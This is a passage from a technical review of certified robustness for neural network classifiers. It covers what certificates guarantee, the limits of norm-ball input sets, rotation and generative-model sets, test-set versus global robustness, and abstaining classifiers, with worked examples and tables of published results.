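The charge of security theatre is partly a prediction about human behaviour, and there is little evidence for it. Cullen and colleagues support it with reasoning and an analogy to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for personal data that companies could use in advertising. They call for studies of how users understand such claims. The verification literature's loose use of "safe" and "correctness" does make the misunderstanding they fear more likely.

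### What a certificate can still do

Certified accuracy counts only certified answers that are also correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label would earn a certificate for every image, but its certified accuracy would be only 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. The measure therefore does not reward stable errors. However, it is an average over images with known labels. If a network with a certified accuracy of 56% gives a certified answer to a new image, we cannot tell from that figure whether the answer is right.

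A certificate can also stop an attacker whose changes are limited in size, even when nobody knows the true label. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard procedure, in which the system checks each input it receives, uses the prediction if it is certified, and otherwise abstains. Let r be the size of the largest change the attacker can make. If the received input has a certificate that covers every change up to r, the network gives the same class to everything within r of that input. This includes the original input, because distance is the same in both directions, so the attack has not changed the predicted class.

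Suppose the attacker can change each number in the small network's input by at most 0.2. From (1.6, 1.4), the attacker can push towards class A only as far as (1.8, 1.2). The network answers A there, but that answer holds only under changes smaller than 0.05. The system requires a certificate for changes up to 0.2, so it abstains. To get a wrong answer past this check, the attacker would need to change each number by more than 0.35. The earlier attack succeeded because it used a change of 0.4.

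The certificate has to cover the reverse of every change the attacker can make. For changes measured by a norm, the reversed changes form the same set. But if an attacker can insert words into a text, the certificate must cover deletions, because deleting the inserted words restores the original.

Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker who stays within the certified limit can't change the prediction, but they object that the prediction may still be wrong. The guarantee doesn't answer this objection, because the procedure gives the user the answer that the network would have given without the attack. If the network misclassifies one in five certified images without an attack, it will still misclassify them under an attack within the limit.

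The same procedure makes a missing certificate useful as a warning. Cullen and colleagues consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable, actionable information that these methods currently provide. A missing certificate does not prove that an input is adversarial, and false alarms can be common. In the ImageNet test, smoothing failed to certify about 30% of the images, so a system that abstained each time would need another way to handle those inputs. The warning is practical where a person or a second sensor can take over, but much less so where the network must answer.

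A small radius might also warn of ordinary mistakes. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) estimated how far images lay from the nearest change of class. For one standard network, the median distance was about five times greater for correct predictions than for wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct prediction had a larger distance than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time. These distances come from a quick attack and are not certified, but they suggest that more stable predictions are more likely to be correct.

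Greater robustness did not make this warning more reliable. Adversarial training nearly quadrupled the median distance for correct predictions but also tripled it for wrong ones, and the 83% figure barely changed. Errors are easier to detect when the network's wrong answers are fragile, but ordinary robust training makes those answers more stable too. Yan and Weng therefore designed a training method that pushes correctly classified images away from the boundary between classes and pulls misclassified ones towards it.

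Certified radii may be less informative than these estimated distances. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) compares the radii of two smoothed networks with their confidence scores for the same images and finds very little correlation. The sampling procedure also limits the radius, to about 0.95 for the ImageNet network, and radii cannot rank the many images that reach this limit. Radii could still be linked to correctness, since confidence is itself an imperfect guide to it. But an attacker who can make larger changes can aim for a wrong answer with a large radius, as in the attack that ended at (2, 1). Cullen and colleagues accordingly treat the size of a certificate as a heuristic for ranking risks, without theoretical support.

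Engineers can check that the reference output is right only if they compute the certificate before deployment. They can then use labelled test images as reference inputs and discard those that the network gets wrong. Each remaining certificate extends a known correct answer to a region, as long as the true class is the same throughout it, but inputs met later may lie outside all of these regions. After deployment, the system can certify each input as it arrives, so every input has its own region, but no label is available to confirm the answer at its centre. The evidence that the answer is right then has to come from ordinary accuracy tests, and it is only as strong as the resemblance between the test inputs and the inputs met in use.

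## Which input changes the guarantee covers

The third premise requires the right answer to stay the same across the input set, and whether it does depends on how the person writing the guarantee chooses that set. If the set is too small, it leaves out changes that an attacker or bad weather can easily produce. If it is too large, it includes pictures that show something else, and the guarantee then requires the network to give the wrong answer for them. The usual choice is a norm ball, which contains every input within a fixed ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance of the reference input, and it can have both faults at once.

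### Why norm balls became the standard

Testing a network on altered images requires a correct label for each one. If changes within a small enough norm ball never alter the class, a program can give every image in the ball the original's label and mark the network's answers automatically. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) trace this practice to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which treated the norm ball as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would carry over to other problems. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty later papers on defences that used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen test input and may change it only up to a fixed norm.

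Norm balls also suit verifiers, because an ℓ∞ ball is a box in which each input value has its own lower and upper limit. The file format that verification tools share could express boxes from the start. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it could not express general linear constraints, such as a rule that two pixels must change together, until a new version in 2026.

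### What a radius in one norm is worth in another

A guarantee in one norm implies a guarantee in the other, but often a much weaker one. Suppose a network is safe against every change with an ℓ2 size of up to r. A change that moves each of d input numbers by ε has an ℓ2 size of ε√d, so the guarantee covers it only if

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{r}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A given ℓ2 radius implies a smaller ℓ∞ radius as the image gets larger. The table shows the ℓ∞ radius that follows from an ℓ2 radius of 1, and the ℓ2 radius needed to cover the common ℓ∞ limit of 8 brightness steps.

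| Images | Input numbers d | ℓ∞ radius from an ℓ2 radius of 1 | ℓ2 radius needed for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 9.1/255 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4.6/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.66/255 | 12.2 |

On ImageNet, a radius of 1 covers a change of one brightness step to at most 65,025 of the 150,528 values in an image.

Cullen and colleagues prove a theorem about certificates in one norm and attacks in another, and the theorem gives the same figures for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It identifies changes that a certificate does not cover, but does not show that the network errs on any of them. For the small network at (2, 1), dividing the ℓ2 radius of 0.354 by √2 gives the true ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, because the nearest failure changes both inputs equally. A network that relied on a single pixel would have the same radius in both norms, so the conversion would understate its ℓ∞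 radius by a factor of √d.

In the other direction, an ℓ∞ radius of ε guarantees only an ℓ2 radius of ε, since an attacker may put the whole ℓ2 change into one pixel. An ℓ∞ guarantee of 8/255 therefore covers an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) tested networks trained to be provably robust in ℓ∞. For more than 99% of test images, the proofs could not rule out an error at the ℓ2 sizes it tested. Attacks found harmful ℓ2 changes for far fewer images, so for most of that 99%, it is unknown whether a harmful change exists.

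### Harmless changes outside the ball

Some changes that a person barely notices have a large norm. If the left half of a 28-by-28-pixel picture is black and the right half is white, shifting the picture one pixel to the right turns a column of 28 pixels from white to black. This change has an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible, and an ℓ2 size of 5.3. Gilmer and colleagues give a one-pixel shift as an example of a subtle change that falls outside the usual limits.

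Changes in lighting have a similar effect. Brightening an ImageNet photograph by adding 0.1 to every value changes it by an ℓ2 distance of about 39, dozens of times larger than the radii that smoothing certifies.

Camera movement is harder to describe because it shifts near objects in the picture more than distant ones. If a camera has a focal length of 500 pixels, moving it sideways by 1 centimetre shifts an object 2 metres away by 2.5 pixels and an object 10 metres away by half a pixel. The movement may also reveal something that a nearer object was hiding. A guarantee for camera movement therefore requires a model of the scene as well as the photograph.

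Norm balls also contain changes that are unlikely to occur. In *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026) object that a norm ball for video assumes an adversary who can add noise to every frame, whereas real disturbances follow patterns in space and time. A verifier that searches the full ball may reject a network because of a sequence that no camera would record.

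### Changes of class inside the ball

A network is excessively invariant if it keeps its answer when the right answer has changed. Robustness research usually focuses on the opposite fault, in which a network changes its answer when it should not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for excessive invariance in digit classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each of 100 random test digits, their program found the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones.

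With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 21% of the automatic alterations. With a limit of 0.4, the share was 37% for automatic alterations and 88% for digits edited by hand. Tramèr and colleagues then tested the 0.4 images on a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at that limit. On the automatic alterations, the network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time and the label people now gave 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched people's label 12% of the time. The proof was correct, and the network kept its answers as guaranteed.

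The result shows that accuracy under attack can fall below certified accuracy, which is usually treated as a minimum. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves that this minimum holds for any attack within the limit ε, but the proof assumes that inputs of different classes lie at least 2ε apart and that the true class never changes within ε of an ordinary input. That assumption is false for digits at ε = 0.4, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

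Training for robustness made this fault worse. When changes of up to 0.3 altered the class people saw in an image, an undefended network agreed with the new label on 33% of the images, and an adversarially trained one on none. This is partly because the digits consist almost entirely of black and white pixels, so a network could round every pixel to black or white, ignoring any change below 0.5, and still do well on the test set. With a limit of 0.4, an editor can fade an old stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4. A person looks at the grey strokes, but the rounded picture stays the same.

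A smaller ball avoids the problem for images of digits. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* says that an ℓ∞ limit of about 0.1 rules out a change of class, because these images are nearly black and white. It also notes that Szegedy and colleagues, who measured changes in ℓ2, had not derived such a limit.

For photographs, no single ℓ2 radius separates harmless changes from harmful ones. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. Brightening a 224-by-224-pixel photograph by adding 0.05 to every value is a change of almost the same size, 19.4. An ℓ2 ball large enough to include the brighter goldfinch therefore also includes the pineapple. Current ImageNet certificates cover much smaller changes, and Tramèr and colleagues accept that the conflict isn't yet apparent in networks for complex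 images. It may be closer for CIFAR-10, where they cite evidence that ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual limit, can reliably mislead human labellers.

They also show why nobody is likely to find a perfect measure of distance. Suppose a measure always placed two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes. Someone could then classify every picture correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving each new picture the label of the nearest example. Finding such a measure is therefore at least as hard as solving the recognition problem.

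### Counterexamples that are not errors

When more than one answer is reasonable, a verifier can count an answer as an error even though a person would accept it. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this happens by running a leading verifier on 1,000 digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used other networks in place of a human expert, nine for the digits and thirteen for the CIFAR-10 images, and counted an answer as reasonable if about 30% of those networks gave it.

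For one network that classifies digits, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, the panel accepted the network's new answer in 48 of 695 counterexamples, or 6.9%. The researchers then checked the panel's judgements by eye, and their corrections raised the total to 79, or 11.4%, although the paper reports 12.86%. For one CIFAR-10 network, the corrected count was 35 of 615, or 5.7%.

Changes of 0.03 are too faint to turn one digit into another. The examples in the paper suggest that the original images were often ambiguous, such as a 0 that also looks like a 6. Most counterexamples were still genuine errors. For the same digit network, allowing several reasonable answers only raised the number of images that the verifier proved robust from 294 to 307.

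### Attackers who ignore the limit

Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally must get past software that recognises the broadcast, but can crop the picture or add a thick border because viewers will put up with it. A spammer writes a message from scratch, so has no original to stay close to. Knocking over a stop sign or putting a bag on it is an easier way to make a self-driving car miss it than computing a subtle pattern of stickers. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need an undetectable change, and could not find a compelling example.

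One study grouped attackers by what they must preserve. Some must keep the content recognisable, some must only avoid suspicion, and others can submit anything. To test changes that were larger than tiny perturbations but still constrained, the researchers attacked the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues by rewriting the background while leaving the digit and its immediate surroundings unchanged. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack, which needed no knowledge of the network, drew a random line across the image and took a median of six attempts to cause an error. These changes were so large that a norm ball containing them would also contain images of other digits, so no norm-ball guarantee could have covered them without also requiring the classifier to give those other digits the same label.

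An attacker may not need to change an input at all. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, someone who submits 20 of them at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one error. Some defences increase the error rate on ordinary inputs, and Gilmer and colleagues argue that such defences should be presumed to make a system less secure unless there is evidence otherwise. Goodfellow disagrees with part of this argument in the same paper. He thinks the right balance depends on how often an attacker is present, and that research on small changes can be useful basic science even without an immediate security purpose.

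The main defence of norm balls is that they are a minimum test, though an unrealistic one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, calls the norm-ball model "highly limited" but argues that a network which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard test of defences, describes robustness to small-norm changes as necessary but not sufficient. Mangal and colleagues add that methods developed for norm balls can be adapted to other sets, and that nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning in general. A second network could judge whether two pictures mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

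Treating robustness within a norm ball as a minimum requirement gives a good reason to study it, but less support for a safety argument, because meeting a minimum requirement doesn't establish that a system is safe. The requirement may not even be necessary in every application. Attacks on individual pixels assume, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge, that the attacker has complete control over the network's input. Someone who can only put stickers on a road sign doesn't have that control. Norm balls fit best where the size of a disturbance has a physical or technical limit, as with the noise of a tested sensor.

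### Sets built from rotations

A guarantee can cover large changes if it defines them by their cause. The set of all rotations of a photograph by up to 10 degrees depends only on the angle, even though each rotation may alter thousands of pixel values. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) developed DeepG, a way to enclose such sets, because methods for norm balls could not certify rotation or scaling. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) made it much faster. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and intend it for recognising runways during landing.

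Each pixel in a rotated picture is a blend of nearby pixels from the original, and the blend changes with the angle. Computing the exact set of rotated pictures is too hard, so the method encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines that depend on the angle. It fits the lines to a few sampled angles, then moves them apart by a margin based on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and each line can change. If that gap can change by at most 0.2 per degree and the method checks it every 0.1 degrees, every angle is within 0.05 degrees of a checked one, so the gap differs from the nearest checked value by at most 0.01. A verifier then checks the network on every picture whose pixel values lie between the lines.

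The enclosure is tighter over a narrow range of angles, so the method splits a wide range into pieces. With 6-degree pieces, it proved 86 of 100 test digits robust to rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. With 1-degree pieces, it proved 98 robust, which were all the digits the network classified correctly without rotation. It took 0.40 seconds per digit, compared with 211 for the original DeepG. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 65% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 74%. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, it certified 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network without special training for rotation.

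A person still has to check that the class stays the same throughout each of these sets. A 6 is still a 6 after a rotation of 30 degrees but becomes a 9 after 180. The computed rotation also differs from what a tilted camera would record, because the formula fills the empty corners with black where the camera would capture more of the scene. The guarantee covers only rotation, so a rotated picture with a little added noise may fall outside it.

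### Sets drawn by a generative model

Changes in weather and facial expression have no simple formula like the one for rotation. A generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, can produce these changes instead. Shifting the numbers in a particular direction might add fog or close a person's eyes. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, use such directions to define input sets and certify classifiers against changes in weather, artistic style and whether eyes are open or closed.

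Joining the generative model to the classifier forms one larger network whose input is the short list. A guarantee for a stretch of one direction then covers every picture the model generates along it. The size of that stretch has no natural unit, so people have to look at the pictures to see how much fog it represents. If the model generates unrealistic fog, the proof covers those unrealistic pictures and may not cover real fog. The guarantee for the classifier therefore depends on a second learned system, much like the judging network that Mangal and colleagues warn about.

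### Counting edits to a text

Guarantees for language often measure input changes by edit distance, because text has no brightness values to adjust. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Cullen and colleagues mention edit-distance certificates alongside norm-based ones.

Even a small edit distance covers a very large set of sentences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, replacing one word of a 20-word sentence gives about a million possible sentences, and replacing two gives about 475 billion. But edit distance is a poor measure of change in meaning. "The drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" are one insertion apart, so a guarantee that covers a single insertion would require a classifier to treat them alike. A faithful rewording may change every word and lie far outside the set. Edit distance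 therefore has the same two faults as the norm ball for pictures, and the harmful one, including inputs with a different meaning, can appear after a single edit.

### The shape of the certified region

A norm ball extends the same distance in every direction, so the nearest failure limits its size in all of them. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) shows this for ReLU networks, where the inputs that share a class form a region with flat sides. Its method finds the largest norm ball around the reference input that fits inside the region. Inputs between the ball and the more distant sides are also safe, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

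The small network shows how much this can leave out. Near (2, 1), it answers A wherever the first input exceeds the second by more than 0.5. An ℓ∞ ball of size 0.2 around that point is a square with sides of 0.4. The network also answers A throughout the box in which the first input runs from 1.8 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1.2. This box has nine times the area of the square but comes no closer to the nearest failure.

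Combining certificates is one way to use the extra room. The network gives the same class at every point in the first certified ball, so the certified ball around any of those points is safe too. If such balls surround the reference input on all sides, its certified radius can grow. *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (2022) used this method to improve the certificates of more than 80% of TinyImageNet images, with an average gain of 5%.

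Another way is to let the region extend further in some directions than in others. *ANCER Anisotropic Certification via Sample wise Volume Maximization* does this by seeking the region with the largest volume. But volume can be a misleading goal. A rectangle 100 units long and 0.01 wide has the same area as a square with sides of 1, but it offers almost no protection against changes across its width. When the input has hundreds of numbers, a few long sides can make the volume large even if many others are short.

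Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026), in *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?*, therefore measure a box by what they call its apothem instead of its volume. In geometry, the apothem is the distance from a polygon's centre to the middle of a side. Their program finds the best box by this measure by repeatedly calling a verifier, and the number of calls grows only in proportion to the width of the input domain. They also prove that a program relying on such calls cannot achieve the same for volume, even if the calls took no time. In a preliminary comparison on images of digits and clothing, the shortest side of their boxes was at least twice as long as in existing work.

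Larger boxes make the third premise harder to satisfy. This kind of search stops where the network's answer changes, but it does not detect changes in the true class. In the small network, the certificate for the box from 1.8 to 3 is correct whether or not A is the right answer at (3, 0), so someone who knows the task has to decide how far the box may extend.

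## Guarantees for one input, for a dataset and for all inputs

The fourth premise of the safety argument is that the inputs a system meets in use fall inside certified sets. Certificates that engineers compute in advance around test images rarely cover those inputs. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) measured the distance from each image in a standard test set of handwritten digits to its nearest neighbour. The closest pair were 0.33 apart in ℓ∞, and most were much further apart. A guarantee for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, or even 0.3, around one test digit therefore covers none of the others. It covers altered copies of that digit but is unlikely to cover a newly written one. Cullen and colleagues note that a radius is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart real inputs lie, because a ball of radius 2 might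 contain every sample in a dataset or only the one at its centre.

Researchers make four different claims about robustness, and each has different consequences for a new input.

| Claim | What someone has proved | Consequence for a new input |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | The class is the same everywhere within ε of one reference input | None, unless the new input is within ε of that one |
| Certified share of a test set | Local robustness holds at, say, 70% of the test inputs | An estimate of the chance that a proof would succeed there |
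| Run-time certificate | Local robustness holds at the input that has just arrived | A guarantee within ε of it, or no certificate |
| Global robustness | A stated condition holds for every pair of nearby inputs in the whole input space | The condition holds there too |

### What a test-set figure says about new inputs

Designers want a network to be robust at every input that matters, but Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen point out that nobody can formally characterise those inputs. Researchers use a test set instead. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), for example, defines a network's robustness over a dataset as the fraction of inputs that are certifiably robust.

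This share is an estimate of a probability, which one can call distributional robustness:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f \text{ is robust at } x \text{ within } \varepsilon\big]$$

Here D is the population from which the inputs come. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) studies the complementary quantity, the "vulnerable mass", which is the share of the data within a given perturbation of the boundary. This share grows as the permitted perturbation grows, and a single test-set figure gives its value for only one perturbation size. The increase can be steep, as it was for the ten digit classifiers described earlier.

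Suppose a verifier certifies 700 of 1,000 test images drawn at random from D. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval for the share of D that the verifier can certify runs from about 67% to 73%. If it certified 70 of 100 images, the interval would be 61% to 79%. Even if it certified all 1,000 images, D could still contain inputs it cannot certify. If these made up 0.3% of D, a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

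The interval applies only to new inputs from the same population. Suppose the verifier certifies 80% of daylight scenes and 30% of night scenes. If 80% of the test images show daylight scenes and the rest show night scenes, it certifies 70% overall. If night scenes make up half of the images in winter, the figure drops to 55%, far outside the interval, although the network has not changed. Cullen and colleagues warn that results on the usual research datasets may not transfer even to data of the same kind, partly because of geographic and cultural biases in how people collected those datasets.

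The average is irrelevant when an attacker can choose the reference input. If 70% of photographs have certificates, an attacker who picks ten at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one without a certificate, and can then look for an adversarial example near it.

A larger test set narrows the interval but takes longer to verify. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's program, BaVerLy, saves time by checking similar images together. It analyses each image's input set separately through the first layers, then merges the sets for images of the same class at a middle layer, where the network's internal values for them are more alike. If the joint proof fails, BaVerLy removes the image most likely to have caused the failure and continues with the others. This cut the average time for a set of images from 13 hours to 5 hours. The output is the same collection of local proofs, so unseen images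 still have no guarantee.

### Differences between training runs

A certified share also applies only to the trained network it was measured on. After finding large differences between digit classifiers of almost equal accuracy, Le and Cao repeated the experiment with ten networks that detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. Across the ten networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points, while the certified share had a standard deviation of between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the size of change allowed. The standard deviation was largest at a limit of 0.0009, where the average certified share was 39.1%.

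Le and Cao then split each set of 100 test images in half to see whether a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was never below 0.966 for digits, but ranged from 0.311 to 0.834 for the Mars images. The small samples may partly explain the weaker correlations for Mars. With 50 images in each half, sampling error can reach about 7 points, which is as large as most of the differences between the Mars networks.

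Le and Cao also surveyed eleven papers that reported improvements in certified robustness. The largest gain in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that such gains are unconvincing, because a different random seed could produce a bigger change. The comparison is suggestive, but their own networks had ordinary training. Many of the surveyed papers used training or architectures designed for certification, and those results might vary less between seeds. Le and Cao describe their work as preliminary, with few seeds and a single architecture.

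Each certificate is still valid, because it is a proof about one particular network. But a company that retrains its network cannot reuse the old figure, even if the data, the design and the accuracy are the same. Le and Cao also object to training several networks and keeping the one with the highest share, because that amounts to tuning on the test set. Measuring the chosen network again on fresh images would largely answer this objection, and the digit results suggest that it would still be a good choice on those images.

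### Allowing some bad inputs

Probabilistic robustness allows a small share of the input set to produce errors. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, give the usual definition, in which y is the correct class of x and κ is the tolerated share:

$$\Pr_{x' \text{ uniform},\ \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon}\big[f(x') \ne y\big] \le \kappa$$

Testing this requires only running the network on random members of the set, so it works for networks too large to verify. If 299 random inputs produce no error, the share of bad inputs is below 1% with 95% confidence. Mu and Lim recommend an exact statistical test of this kind and criticise an earlier method that relied on the average of 100 samples. If 100 samples produce no error, the failure rate could still be almost 3%.

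Such a bound is enough when the disturbances are random, the test draws them from the same distribution as the one met in use, and the system can tolerate the remaining failures. It is not enough against an adversary, even when κ is tiny. The linear classifier from the start of the report adds 784 pixels with weights of +1 or −1. Suppose an image's score is 20 above the threshold. If every pixel moves independently at random by up to 0.1, the chance of an error is below one in 100 billion by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers. An attacker, who can choose the direction in which each pixel moves, can cause an error by moving each one by only 0.026.

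Mu and Lim extend the idea to a whole dataset with tower robustness, the probability that a network correctly classifies a random neighbour within ε of a randomly drawn input. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on this probability, because an image with a certified correct answer has no misclassified neighbours. Sampling can provide evidence for the other images. For example, if at least 99% of the neighbours are classified correctly for 95% of inputs, tower robustness is at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. Mu and Lim compared six training methods on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 8/255. The best had a lower bound of over 90.6%, and adversarial training came second with just over 80%.

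They defend the measure by arguing that certified accuracy also gives only a probability for a new input, and that requiring no adversarial examples is too strict. The first argument holds for certified accuracy measured on a test set, but a certificate computed for the new input itself removes that uncertainty. They also overstate the bound by calling it a guarantee of adversarial robustness, since tower robustness is accuracy under random noise. Szegedy and colleagues showed with a digit classifier that this accuracy can be high even when a search can fool the network on every image.

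### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

The obvious way to cover every input is to require local robustness at all of them, so that any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same class. Only a classifier that gives every input the same class can meet this requirement. To see why, take any two inputs, a and b, and divide the straight line between them into n equal steps, each no longer than ε:

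$$x_i = a + \frac{i}{n}(b-a), \qquad n \ge \frac{\|b-a\|}{\varepsilon}$$

Each point receives the same class as the next, so

$$f(a) = f(x_1) = f(x_2) = \dots = f(b)$$

Since a and b could be any two inputs, the classifier is constant. For digit images with pixel values from 0 to 1, a chain of only ten steps of ℓ∞ size 0.1 leads from any 3 to any 8.

The result holds in any connected space, meaning one that does not fall into separate pieces, because small steps from a can reach every input in such a space. Two inputs within ε of each other are either both reachable from a or both unreachable, so any unreachable inputs would form a separate piece of the space.

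Even if the radius can differ between inputs, some inputs have no valid positive radius. Any line from an input of class A to one of class B contains a point with inputs of different classes arbitrarily close to it. In the small network used throughout the report, the line from (2, 1) to (1, 2) passes through (1.8, 1.2), where the class is A, and (1.7, 1.3), where it is B, so such a point lies between them.

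The proof does not show that any real input is fragile. The images between a 3 and an 8 are faint blends of the two, and the class may change at a blend that nobody would write.

Regression avoids the problem because small changes in the output can add up. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a form of global robustness that requires any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in a box-shaped input space, to have outputs within δ of each other. Over ten steps of size ε, the output can change by up to 10δ, so the function need not be constant.

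### Refusing to answer near a boundary

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, made global robustness achievable for classifiers by adding an output, written ⊥, that means the classifier abstains. A classifier F is globally robust at ε if, for all inputs x₁ and x₂,

$$\|x_1 - x_2\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ F(x_1) = F(x_2)\ \text{ or }\ F(x_1) = \bot\ \text{ or }\ F(x_2) = \bot$$

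A chain of small steps from one class to another must now pass through a zone where the classifier abstains.

One can build such a classifier from an ordinary one by releasing an answer only when it has a certificate of radius ε/2. If the system answers at two inputs that are at most ε apart, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so both certificates cover it. Both answers must then equal the original network's class at the midpoint, so they are the same.

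The small network predicts A when the first input exceeds the second by more than 0.5, and B when the difference is smaller. With certificates of radius 0.2 in ℓ∞, the new version answers A when the difference is above 0.9, answers B when it is below 0.1, and abstains in between. An attacker must change at least one input by more than 0.4 to switch the answer from A to B or from B to A.

The definition still allows the system to switch between answering and abstaining. The system abstains at (1.6, 1.4), where the correct class is B, so the attack described earlier can get the wrong answer A by moving each number by only slightly more than 0.35. Moving each number by 0.05 from (2, 1) is enough to make the system abstain, so an attacker who only wants to stop it working may need only a very small change.

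Abstention also has a drawback when there is no attacker, because real inputs can fall inside the abstaining zone and get no answer. Leino and colleagues hoped that only unrealistic inputs would fall there, and trained networks for this purpose. They computed the certificates from a limit on how fast the scores can change. The table gives percentages of test images, with the radius measured in ℓ2 distance.

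| Images | Certificate radius | Ordinary network, correct | Their network, correct before abstaining | Their network, correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 95.7 |
| Digits | 1.58 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 85.7 | 77.0 | 58.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.14 | 35.9 | 35.5 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the system withholds a correct answer for 18.6% of the images. An attack found harmful changes for 7.8% of the images, so the network was not robust on those images and abstaining was correct. The other 10.8% may include robust images that the certificates were too loose to cover.

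### Certificates at run time

A system that certifies each input as it arrives satisfies the fourth premise for every answer it gives, because each answer comes with its own certified set. This holds even if the input is unlike the test data or an attacker chose it. But the certificate doesn't establish that the answer is right, and the definition doesn't require the network to abstain on unfamiliar inputs. For example, the small network's abstaining version answers A at (100, 0), even if that input is unfamiliar.

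A system that needs certificates while it is running also needs them quickly. Leino and colleagues certified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds, because each certificate takes one run of the network. Randomized smoothing took more than ten hours, or about 3.7 seconds per image. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 0.033 seconds for each. Smoothing can run on many processors at once, as Cullen and colleagues note, and it suits more kinds of network and often gives larger certificates. Le and Cao's verifier was allowed up to five minutes per image, which is acceptable before deployment but too slow for a moving car.

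### Proving a property of the whole input space

Engineers can also try to prove global robustness for an already trained network. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses a symmetric property that requires the network to give any two inputs within ε of each other the same class if its confidence is above a threshold τ at both. This is the same as Leino and colleagues' definition applied to a system that abstains whenever its confidence is τ or lower.

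An older, asymmetric property applies even if the network is confident about only one of the two inputs, so an input classified with high confidence cannot have any neighbour of another class. Athavale and colleagues show the difference with a network whose input is one number, x, and whose two scores are x and 0. Its confidence exceeds 75% only when x is above about 1.099 or below about −1.099. These regions are about 2.2 apart, so the symmetric property holds at ε = 1.5. The asymmetric property fails because the network is confident about 1.1 but assigns −0.4, which is 1.5 away, to the other class with low confidence. If a person reviews every low-confidence answer, the symmetric property is the relevant one.

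Both properties compare two runs of the network, which makes them harder to prove than local robustness. A verifier that divided the input space into pieces and checked each separately would miss pairs whose inputs fall in different pieces. TwoSafe, a program by Athavale and colleagues, follows both runs through the layers together and keeps a separate bound on the difference between them. The earlier method had worked on networks with up to 15 ReLUs, and TwoSafe handled one with 500.

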